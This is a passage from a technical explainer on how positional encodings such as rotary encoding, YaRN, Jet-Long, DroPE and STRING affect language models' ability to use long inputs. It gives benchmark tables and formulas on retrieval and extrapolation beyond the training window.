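|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
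| Ordinary rotary | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Half the channels rotated | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| All channels rotated, none slowly | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| RoPE-ID without score scaling | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with score scaling | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary rotary with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

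Rotating half the channels at the original range of speeds improved accuracy at the training length but did not prevent the collapse, because some of the rotated channels were still slow. This differs from p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest channels unrotated. Removing all slow rotation prevented the sudden collapse, but the models still retrieved poorly, even at 4,096 tokens, because no channel could keep a match stable over a long distance. Only models that combined the two changes performed well at both lengths beyond the window.

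Score scaling doubled the accuracy of the smaller RoPE-ID model at 16,384 tokens. Dilution therefore remains a separate problem even when every rotation angle appeared in training.

RoPE-ID was about as accurate as YaRN, which changes an ordinary rotary model after training. On LongBench, a collection of tasks such as answering questions about documents, RoPE-ID scored higher at one billion parameters (15.8% against 14.1% at 16,384 tokens) and lower at three billion (17.9% against 19.6%). However, YaRN had the advantage of being given each input's final length in advance.

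### Rescaling the rotations

YaRN is one of several methods that slow the rotation so that a longer input stays within the angles seen in training. Let L be the training window, L′ the new length and s = L′/L the scale factor. Each method replaces a channel's rotation speed θᵣ with a new speed θᵣ′.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) proposed the simplest version, which slows every channel equally:

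θᵣ′ = θᵣ / s

This is the same as dividing every position number by s. At twice the length, position 8,000 becomes position 4,000.

A Reddit user called bloc97 proposed NTK-aware scaling in the same year. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The method changes the rotary base b instead:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))
θᵣ′ = (b′)^(−2r/d)

This slows the slowest channel by the full factor s, leaves the fastest unchanged and slows those in between by intermediate amounts.

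Peng and colleagues treat channels according to the number of turns they complete within the training window, T = Lθᵣ/2π. Their method, YaRN, uses a weight γ that is 0 when T is below 1, 1 when T is above 32, and (T − 1)/31 in between. The new speed is

θᵣ′ = (1 − γ) · θᵣ/s + γ · θᵣ

YaRN slows channels that complete less than one turn over the training window by the full factor s, and it doesn't change channels that complete more than 32 turns. These limits worked well for LLaMA models. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (1 + 0.1 ln s)² to sharpen the attention weights. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to the values that gave LLaMA models the lowest perplexity.

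Applied to the two channels from the earlier example, with the length doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the methods give:

| Method | Fast channel 8: angle between neighbouring tokens | Slow channel 56: angle at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 18.1° | 148.4° |
| Position interpolation | 9.1° | 74.2° |
| NTK-aware scaling | 16.6° | 80.2° |
| YaRN | 18.1° | 74.2° |

In training, the slow channel covered angles up to 74.2 degrees. Position interpolation keeps the slow channel within that range but halves the angle between neighbours in the fast channel. For a positional head trained to attend one place back, the preferred angle would now occur two places back. The model needs fine-tuning to correct this.

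NTK-aware scaling changes the fast channel less than position interpolation does, but it takes the slow channel about six degrees past its trained range. Peng and colleagues say this is why it does better than position interpolation without fine-tuning but worse with fine-tuning. YaRN leaves the fast channel unchanged and keeps the slow one within its trained range. It slows channel 32, which completes 6.5 turns within the training window, to about 59% of its original speed. At this scale factor, YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by about 1.14.

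Preserving the fast channels also helps on short inputs. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens and fine-tuned it for 400 steps with each method. The original model scored 35.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Position interpolation reduced the score to 25.9% and NTK-aware scaling reduced it to 27.7%. YaRN scored 30.0%, or 32.7% without the adjustment to the attention scores.

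### YaRN compared with cropping the input

As with ALiBi, a rescaled model's low perplexity on long inputs could mean that it doesn't use the distant part. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They compared a model rescaled with YaRN, without further training, to one whose input they cropped to the training window.

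Both approaches kept perplexity steady on inputs up to twice the original length. The researchers then hid a seven-digit number in text from Paul Graham's essays and asked the models for it at the end. With either approach, the models could not retrieve numbers far from the question.

Results for SmolLM, a model with about 360 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens, follow the same pattern. The success rates below are averages over all hiding places:

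| Input length | YaRN | NTK-aware scaling | Share of the input that fits in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × window | 48.3% | 29.8% | 50% |
| 4 × window | 25.6% | 14.4% | 25% |
| 8 × window | 12.2% | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The last column shows the percentages a cropped model would score if it always found the number when it was inside the window. YaRN's scores are almost identical to these. Position interpolation scored zero on inputs twice as long as the window, as expected of a method that disturbs positional heads.

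Gelberg and colleagues argue that rescaling after training makes such failures inevitable. To keep a slow channel within its trained range, any method must slow it by at least the scale factor, which also changes scores at distances seen in training. In channel 56, for example, a perfect match 4,000 tokens back contributes 0.30 to the score before rescaling and 0.81 after. The change in angle grows with distance, so it affects distant matches most. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN left the average attention pattern of a positional head almost unchanged but substantially shifted a content head's attention to tokens around the hidden number.

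Rescaling must therefore change some of the scores the model learned to use, but experiments disagree on whether the model then loses access to distant text. Wertheimer and colleagues found that with YaRN, the one-billion-parameter model kept 88% of its RULER score when the input doubled, and the larger model's score rose slightly. Cropping half of each input should have lowered both models' scores much more. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Gelberg and colleagues' remedy is to remove the rotary encoding after pretraining and briefly retrain the model.

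### Extending the window without further training

Jet-Long, which Tang and colleagues at Nvidia published in July 2026, also works without retraining. It treats near and distant tokens differently. Tokens within 2,048 places of the query keep their ordinary positions. For more distant tokens, the method divides the position numbers of the query and key by a whole number G and rounds down:

f(x) = ⌊x / G⌋, where G = ⌈current length / training window⌉

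For a model with a window of 32,768 tokens and an input of 131,072, G is 4. A query at position 100,000 and a key at position 20,003 receive the position numbers 25,000 and 5,000. The model treats them as 20,000 tokens apart, a distance within its trained range, instead of 79,997. G is 1 for any input that fits in the window, so the model's behaviour on short inputs doesn't change.

The exact distances between nearby tokens are essential. When Tang and colleagues removed the 2,048-token protected region, Qwen3-4B's RULER accuracy on 65,536-token inputs fell from 76.6% to 4.1%. This is consistent with the role of positional heads, which cannot find the previous token if it shares a position number with its neighbours.

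The following RULER scores are for Llama-3-8B, whose window is 8K (K means 1,024 tokens). Self-Extend is an earlier method that also groups distant positions but uses a fixed group size, in this case 32:

| Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YaRN | 63.4% | 57.3% | 37.8% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Self-Extend | 84.5% | 81.5% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 31.9% |
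| Jet-Long | 91.4% | 87.0% | 73.2% | 57.6% | 43.9% |

Jet-Long recovers almost all the lost accuracy on inputs twice as long as the training window, and about half on inputs sixteen times as long. YaRN's score at 64K is further evidence that extending the window does not always have the same effect as cropping the input, since only an eighth of a 64K input would fit in the original window. However, YaRN's fixed scale factor lowered accuracy even on inputs the original model could handle.

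Other models deteriorate less abruptly. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has a window of 256K tokens, scored 74.7% at that length. With no extension method, it scored 67.2% at 512K and 26.8% at one million tokens. With Jet-Long, it scored 72.0% at 512K and 64.0% at one million.

Some of the remaining loss probably comes from attention dilution, which Jet-Long does not address. Grouping also discards information, because a head cannot use position to distinguish distant tokens that share a position number. Tang and colleagues did not compare their method with models fine-tuned on long text under the same conditions, and most of their evidence for large extensions comes from RULER's synthetic tasks.

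### Fine-tuning on long text

Fine-tuning allows a model to adapt to rescaled rotations. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on passages of 64K tokens from books, using less than 0.1% as much text as its original training. They first set YaRN's scale factor to 16, which extends the 4K window to 64K. They then set it to 32 and trained for another 200 steps on passages of the same length. These are the perplexities of the seven-billion-parameter model on ten long mathematical documents:

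| Scale factor | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.51 | 2.65 | 2.42 | Above 10 |
| 32 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.37 |

Neither version had trained on passages longer than 64K tokens, but only the version with a scale factor of 16 failed at 128K. With a factor of 32, a distance of 128K tokens rotates the slow channels no further than 4K tokens did in the original training. This is good evidence that unfamiliar angles cause the sudden failure, although the factor-32 version also had some extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed scale factor therefore moves the point of failure but doesn't remove it.

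Perplexity is only a partial test of such fine-tuning. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with YaRN, and it became much less accurate at answering questions about texts far longer than those it was fine-tuned on, unless they also randomised its positions.

Wertheimer and colleagues fine-tuned their one-billion-parameter models on sequences of 128K tokens. RoPE-ID was more accurate than YaRN on the longer RULER inputs, but not at every length. Applying YaRN's rescaling to the RoPE-ID model before fine-tuning gave better results than either method alone at every length tested, even though RoPE-ID already kept every rotation within its trained range. The researchers call this result surprising and leave its explanation to future work.

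## Removing the position encoding after pretraining

Rescaling slows the rotary encoding so that it can cover longer inputs. Gelberg and colleagues instead remove the encoding, either late in pretraining or afterwards, and then briefly retrain the model. They call this method DroPE ("dropping positional embeddings"). They argue that language models fail to generalise to longer inputs because they rely too heavily on explicit position information. In their tests, DroPE models found distant information better than rescaled models did, but other experiments cast doubt on their explanation for the failure.

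### How the method works

Deleting the rotary encoding turns the network into a NoPE model, so long inputs no longer rotate its slow channels to unfamiliar angles. But positional heads also lose the fast rotations that help them find the previous token, so the model needs retraining to get word order from the causal mask. Gelberg and colleagues do this retraining on inputs of the original length and call it "recalibration".

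In their small-scale run, they trained a 494-million-parameter rotary model on web text for 14,000 steps of about a million tokens each, with a window of 1,024 tokens. They then removed the encoding from every layer and trained for another 2,000 steps. The final perplexity was 21.73, compared with 21.72 for a model that kept its rotary encoding for all 16,000 steps. Removing the encoding after 8,000 steps gave 22.42, and training without one from the start gave 23.77.

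The method also counters attention dilution. On inputs s times as long as the training window, it multiplies this model's attention scores by 1 + 0.412 ln s, which is about 1.29 at twice the window. The researchers chose 0.412 by minimising perplexity on held-out text of the target length, so the method uses some long text, though not to train the model's weights.

### Why models learn more slowly without an encoding

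Models without an encoding ranked first on the ten reasoning tasks, and in principle they can compute any token's position from the mask. But Gelberg and colleagues found that these models were worse than rotary models at predicting text throughout training. They attribute the gap to heads that favour particular positions, which develop more slowly when a model is trained without an encoding.

They start with an input in which every token is the same, such as "the the the the". In a NoPE model:

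1. All tokens enter the first layer with the same vector, so they all have the same value vector v.
2. Attention weights sum to one, so every head outputs v whatever its weights are. The rest of the layer treats tokens one at a time, so the next layer also receives identical vectors.
3. All the queries are equal and all the keys are equal, so every score is the same. The softmax gives each of the i visible tokens a weight of 1/i.
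4. Changing the query or key matrix changes the shared score but not the weights. The loss stays the same, so the gradients for both matrices are zero.

Under rotary encoding the third step fails, because the scores still vary with distance. To compare the two cases, the researchers measure how strongly a head follows a given positional pattern:

A = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ

Here T is the number of tokens and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The numbers cᵢⱼ describe the pattern and sum to zero for each i. For the pattern "attend to the current token", c is 1 for the current token and −1/(i − 1) for each earlier one. At the fifth position, uniform weights of 0.2 contribute 0.2 − 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0, while a head with all its weight on the current token contributes 1.

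When all the tokens are identical, A and its gradient are zero for every pattern in a NoPE model, but both are non-zero for at least one pattern in a rotary head. A rotary model still can't learn from such an input, because the second step holds for any attention weights, so its loss gradient is also zero. Rotary encoding has an advantage only when the tokens differ at least slightly.

Real tokens differ, but their vectors start training as small random numbers, and Gelberg and colleagues treat them as nearly identical. They prove that if the initial vectors are within a small distance ε of their running average, A and its gradients are at most a constant times ε in every layer of a NoPE model. The constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on input length.

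The researchers also measured these gradients at the start of training for two common patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. The gradients were far smaller in the NoPE model than in the rotary model, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Both the proof and the measurements concern the start of training, so they explain a slow start better than a persistent gap in loss.

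Other experiments confirm that models do worse without the encoding. In *NerVE* (2026), GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 15.20 with rotary encoding and 16.78 without. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports slower training and sudden jumps in loss without an encoding. Query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length, made the jumps less severe. In some models, rotating as little as 10% of the coordinates matched full rotary encoding.

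### Results up to seven billion parameters

Gelberg and colleagues tested the small models on inputs twice as long as the training window. Each text contained four hidden numbers with labels. The model had to return the numbers for several labels, the number for one label, or all the numbers that shared a label. The table gives success rates over 500 trials:

| Model | Several labels | One label | Shared label |
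|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| Rotary with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Rotary and unencoded layers mixed | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

All of these models trained on the same number of tokens, so DroPE's lead does not come from extra training. The model that never had an encoding came close to DroPE on two of the tasks. Pretraining with rotary encoding made the most difference when the model had to look up several labels, although even DroPE failed on most of those trials.

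The researchers then applied DroPE to existing models. SmolLM-360M, pretrained on 600 billion tokens, averaged 53.1% on six benchmarks of ordinary length before recalibration and 53.4% after. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM's average rose from 60.3% to 60.6%.

The smaller SmolLM found a single hidden number in 74.9% of trials on inputs twice as long as its context window, 55.0% at four times and 52.2% at eight times. These rates are well above YaRN's, which fell to about 12% at eight times the window.

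The next table gives average scores on three LongBench tasks: two on answering questions about long texts and one on summarising reports.

| Model | No extension | YaRN | NTK-aware scaling | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 3.0 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 19.7 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 3.1 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.0 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 26.1 |

DroPE scored highest at every size, but its margin depended on the tasks. Across all of LongBench, SmolLM-360M averaged 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN.

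The comparison on existing models is also less even than the one on small models. For DroPE, SmolLM-360M received query-key normalisation and between 30 and 120 billion tokens of further training, while the rescaled versions received neither. Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because although it kept training stable at a high learning rate, recalibration reached a slightly lower loss without it at two lower rates.

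Gelberg and colleagues wrote in a summary for the company Sakana AI that recalibration takes under 1% of the pretraining budget. SmolLM-360M recovered more than 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of its original training. But the full recalibration runs amounted to 5% to 20% of the original training for that model and 2% for SmolLM-1.7B.

### What removal shows about the cause

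The results show that a pretrained model can do without its rotary encoding after brief retraining, but not that a positional shortcut caused the original failure. A rotary model might have learned the right rule for finding a hidden number and failed only because its slow channels reached angles it hadn't seen in training. Deleting the encoding would remove those angles, and the model would recover just as it would if a shortcut had caused the failure. DroPE also retrains the weights and sharpens attention on long inputs, either of which could help for other reasons.

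Models do depend on the rotations in some sense. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) tested this by switching off two neighbouring groups of rotary frequencies at a time in a trained model with 380 million parameters, without retraining it. Switching off the most damaging pair lowered average accuracy on six retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 21.6%, while accuracy on common-sense questions barely changed. All the inputs fitted within the training window, so the rotations were helping the model answer correctly. This dependence makes recalibration necessary, but it is a shortcut only if the rule behind it fails when positions change.

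In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models can keep the rotary encoding and still retrieve distant text without training on long inputs, which suggests that the encoding itself is not the obstacle. Without YaRN, their rotary model, with 345 million parameters and a window of 8K tokens, never found a hidden number in a 16K input. With YaRN and no retraining, it succeeded in 99% of cases at 16K and 44% at 128K, where cropping the input to the original window would keep only a sixteenth of it. This contradicts Gelberg and colleagues' conclusion that rescaling without further training inevitably fails on distant text. However, the test was easier because about 5% of the training examples were similar retrieval tasks and the scoring supplied the correct earlier tokens of each answer.

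Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, also left rotary encoding in place. They started from a checkpoint of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model that already had some layers without a position encoding. They restricted its rotary layers to a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to the most recent 4K tokens, and trained it on another billion tokens with dropout, which randomly sets some coordinates to zero. The model then found a hidden number with perfect accuracy in inputs up to 64 times as long as those in training. Rotary encoding did no harm because the sliding window excluded any distance the model had not seen in training.

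Vasylenko and colleagues offer the broader explanation that models overfit to the length of their training inputs. In a 400-million-parameter transformer trained with weight decay on 2K inputs, performance on longer inputs peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps. Dropout substantially reduced the decline. The number of training steps and regularisation therefore affect generalisation even when the encoding stays the same.

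### Reliance on position without an encoding

A model can learn to depend on position even if it never had a position encoding. Hu and colleagues studied this in a model with sparse attention, in which each query reads only a limited number of text blocks. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict each token's position from the model's internal vectors. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the probes' advantage over a constant guess rose from 40.3% to 47.5%. Over the same period, the model's retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the training length of 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K.

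By contrast, probes on a version that rotated only the faster channels improved on a constant guess by only about 15% at both points, and the model kept at least 80% of its 8K accuracy on inputs of up to 512K. Across the three encodings Hu and colleagues probed, models whose vectors revealed more about absolute position were worse at ranking the relevant text first in long inputs.

One would expect this pattern if the unencoded model had learned rules tied to positions in the training window. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not remove the position information to see whether retrieval recovered. If they are right, DroPE may work partly because recalibration is short, and a model retrained for much longer could learn to depend on positions inferred from the mask. Gelberg and colleagues' longest run used 120 billion tokens, but they compared recalibration lengths only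 on benchmarks of ordinary length, not on distant retrieval.

Other researchers have so far tested only part of DroPE. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, disabled the main rotary encoding of a nine-billion-parameter model partway through training. The loss rose briefly, then recovered at the original input length of 8K. The report contains no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the change helped on longer inputs. The model also has recurrent layers, which can supply word order without a position encoding.

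### Language models that mix rotary and unencoded layers

Several recent models use both rotary layers and layers with no position encoding from the beginning, instead of switching after pretraining. Meta's Llama 4 Scout alternates the two, a design that *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) calls iRoPE. Scout also adjusts the sharpness of attention on long inputs. Lockwood quotes Meta's announcement, which lists the model's context length as 10 million tokens, up from 128K in Llama 3.

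Raschka's catalogue of language model designs lists others. SmolLM3 omits rotary encoding in every fourth layer. Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity use rotary encoding in layers with a sliding window and often omit it in the global layers, which can attend to the whole input. When the global layers omit it, longer inputs don't produce unfamiliar rotary angles in any layer. Gelberg and colleagues' mixed model followed a similar design from *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025), but did worse than DroPE on all three tasks.

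The local layers may also give the global ones a sense of distance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, begin with a sliding-window layer that averages the last w tokens equally. If w is 64, the outputs for neighbouring tokens share 63 of their 64 terms, while outputs 64 tokens apart share none. If the averaged vectors are unrelated to each other, the similarity of two outputs d tokens apart is about

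1 − d/w

for distances up to w, and zero beyond that. Outputs 16 tokens apart therefore have a similarity of 0.75, wherever they are in the input. A global layer without an encoding can use this similarity to favour nearby tokens.

An unencoded global layer does not create such a signal by itself. At position 1,000 it averages about 1,000 tokens, so its output is almost the same as it was ten positions earlier. Dawes and colleagues found the predicted preference for recent tokens in models with up to 350 million parameters, and it grew stronger during training. Their calculation suggests that this distance signal, unlike the one from the causal mask, can persist on long inputs, though it covers only distances within about one window.

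Models with no position encoding can also train better if they mix nearby tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested Canon layers, which combine each token's vector with those just before it. Without these layers, models with no position encoding scored almost zero on the study's synthetic tasks. With the layers, they matched rotary models that also had them, and did slightly better on a test of reasoning depth.

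Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has no rotary layers. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a window of one million tokens. According to the inference software project SGLang, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent form of attention that supplies word order. The other 24 attend to the whole input. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls Kimi K3 the first frontier-level model he knows of without an explicit position encoding in any layer.

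Kimi K3 shows that a very large model can train successfully without an explicit position encoding when other layers carry token order. The model is weaker evidence about the encoding's effect on long inputs, because it differs from its predecessors in several other ways. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that Moonshot's report gives benchmark scores at one million tokens but no measurements of how the model distributes its attention at that length.

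## Distant evidence inside the context window

Language models can also miss information in inputs that fit inside the training window. Every distance in such an input occurred in training, but some occurred so rarely that the model may have learned little about them. This explanation is hard to test because longer inputs usually contain more distracting text and more competition for attention, as well as greater distances.

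### How often each distance occurs in training

In a window of L tokens, a distance of i occurs L − i times, because the first i tokens have nothing that far behind them. A window of nine tokens gives these counts, where distance 0 is a token paired with itself:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

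The three longest distances are a third of the range but account for only 6 of the 45 pairs. In a window of 2,048 tokens, 25% of the pairs are at least 1,024 tokens apart, and 6.3% are at least 1,536 tokens apart.

These figures assume that one document fills the whole window. Real documents are often shorter, and a 300-token document adds nothing to the count for distance 300 or beyond. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, therefore added up the pairs over SlimPajama, a public training corpus:

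f(i) = Σ max(document length − i, 0)

With a 2,048-token window, less than 20% of the token pairs were 1,024 or more positions apart, and less than 5% were 1,536 or more apart.

An and colleagues use these counts to explain why many open models had a short effective context length, the longest input on which a model still meets a chosen standard. On RULER, the standard is Llama 2's score on 4K inputs. Llama 3.1 70B met it only up to 64K, half its window. When the question came at the end of the input, Llama 3.1 8B became much worse at finding facts more than about 90,000 tokens back. Across 13 open models, most failures involved distant facts, those in the first third of the text.

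### Two models with equal exposure

To test the explanation, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter rotary models, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama. At regular intervals they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it in steps of 128 tokens until the model found fewer than two of them.

The model with the longer window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. Exposure to distant tokens could account for much of this difference, because for the same amount of text, full 4,096-token windows contain about twice as many token pairs at distance 1,400 as full 2,048-token windows do.

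The difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared the models by how often each distance had appeared in training. Both reached an effective length of 1,280 after training on about 100 billion pairs at that distance. This suggests that exposure matters more than the size of the window, but the evidence comes from only two models, and exposure always increased along with total training.

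Counting pairs also doesn't measure whether the distant token helps predict the next one. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes weak use of long inputs to training that rarely requires distant information. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on synthetic questions about texts of 4K to 32K tokens, where the answer depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens. This greatly reduced the loss of information from the middle of long inputs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) also reports an effect of training data: a wider range of distances between related tokens led models to favour slower rotary channels.

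### STRING: replacing rare distances with common ones

If rare distances are the problem, a model might do better if it treated distant tokens as though they were closer. An and colleagues' method, STRING, does this without further training. For the last token in a nine-token window, the distances to all nine tokens are initially

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

The method then makes three changes:

1. It drops the rarest distances, here 6, 7 and 8, which leaves three tokens without a distance.
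2. It subtracts a constant S, here 3, from every distance of 3 or more. The row becomes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.
3. It adds a small constant W to the shifted distances. Otherwise the token three places back would have distance 0, like the current token, and the model would confuse it with nearby text.

In general, a distance D becomes

D′ = D if D < S
D′ = D − S + W if D ≥ S

The researchers set S to a third of the window and W to 128. In Llama 3.1's window of 131,072 tokens, the model then treats a token 100,000 places back as about 56,400 places back. The largest distance is about 87,500, just below the point where the 8B model had begun to fail. As in Jet-Long, the nearest tokens keep distances that no other token shares, but many larger distances are shared by two tokens.

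STRING improved scores on RULER at 128K, especially for the larger models:

| Model | Ordinary rotary | STRING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |

Since STRING changes no weights, the two large models must already have been able to use much of the distant information they had been missing. This is strong evidence that the distances were an obstacle, but weaker evidence that their rarity was the reason. An and colleagues also tested YaRN, Self-Extend and two similar methods, configured to keep Llama 3.1 8B within the first two thirds of its trained range. With each method, the model scored slightly lower on RULER than it did unmodified, at 74.4 to 76.8. Avoiding rare distances was therefore not enough, and how a method reassigns distances also matters.

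### Retrieval at a million tokens

The models in those tests date from 2024, and retrieval has improved greatly since then. MRCR v2 is a harder test in which a long conversation contains several identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on the version with eight requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at one million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512K to one million tokens. All three models accepted inputs of a million tokens, so window size was a poor guide to how well a model could use its window.

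Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave scores of 100% for inputs of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% for 512K to one million. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Current models can therefore retrieve text almost perfectly over distances far beyond those at which Llama 3.1 failed. OpenAI doesn't describe the model's position encoding or its training on long text, so the reason for the improvement is unknown.

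Length still lowers scores on tasks that use more of the input. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of connections in a network and must perform an operation on it. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first search at 256K tokens and 79.4 at one million. Breadth-first search explores a network outwards from a starting point, so it combines many entries from the list. On a simpler operation, finding the direct parents of a point, the model scored 97.5 at one million tokens. Both inputs spanned the same range of distances, so much of the difference in scores at that length must come from the difficulty of the search.

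### Adding distance without adding text

Researchers can separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty by keeping a problem the same and moving its parts further apart. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* with four kinds of short problem: school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding three of 50 listed variables. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two.

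The first experiment used essays as padding and tested whether the models could still find the evidence. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence and question without error for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. The model recited and answered in separate runs, so the recitation shows that it could find the evidence when told to, but not that it did so while solving the problem.

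The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model. With 30,000 spaces, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the task of adding variables.

Finally, they masked the padding so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The visible text was then identical to the short version, and the padding could not cause attention dilution. Both models use rotary encoding, so the mask left the attention scores within the evidence and within the question unaffected by the gap, at least in the first layer. Only the distance between the two parts had grown. The table gives accuracy without a gap and the points lost with one:

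| Model | Task | No gap | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adding variables | 97.0% | −35.0 | −50.0 |
| | School mathematics | 86.1% | −3.3 | −19.6 |
| | General knowledge | 62.8% | −15.9 | −21.1 |
| | Programming | 57.3% | −22.0 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Adding variables | 66.0% | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| | School mathematics | 64.5% | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| | General knowledge | 53.8% | −7.5 | −11.8 |
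| | Programming | 34.8% | −8.5 | −7.9 |

This isolates distance better than any test with visible padding. Du and colleagues relate the losses to uneven exposure to positions in training. But a distance of 30,000 tokens is less than a quarter of Llama's window, and in a full window it occurs 77% as often as a distance of 1. Rarity could therefore explain the losses only if most of the training text was much shorter than the window. An and colleagues do note that long, high-quality documents are scarce.

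The gap also makes the positions a model can infer from the causal mask conflict with its position encoding, as in the phase-shift experiments on GPT-2. On programming problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding but only 19.4 with visible spaces, even though the spaces added competing tokens. The empty gap itself may therefore have caused some of the loss.

Another test added tokens but kept the evidence next to the question. With 30,000 spaces before both, accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance between evidence and question hadn't changed, so the likely causes are the added tokens themselves or the greater distance to the opening token, which often acts as the attention sink. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can lower accuracy, wherever the evidence is.

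Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude Sonnet, mostly lost much less accuracy when the researchers put spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and one on general knowledge at 30,000 spaces, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude's general knowledge score, however, fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so refusals or badly formatted answers may have contributed. The researchers couldn't mask the spaces in these models, so the results don't isolate the effect of distance.

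Shortening the input recovered much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essay padding in the original input, this raised its mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without padding.

### Evidence at the start, middle or end

Placement tests keep the length of the input constant and move the evidence. The best-known example, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points, and at worst it fell below the 56.1% the model scored from memory,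 with no passages.

Rare distances can't explain the whole curve. The question came last, so the first passage was the furthest from it and would have been the hardest to use if rare distances were the only cause. The curve also appeared in both MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi, and LongChat-13B, which uses rotary encoding, so it isn't specific to one encoding.

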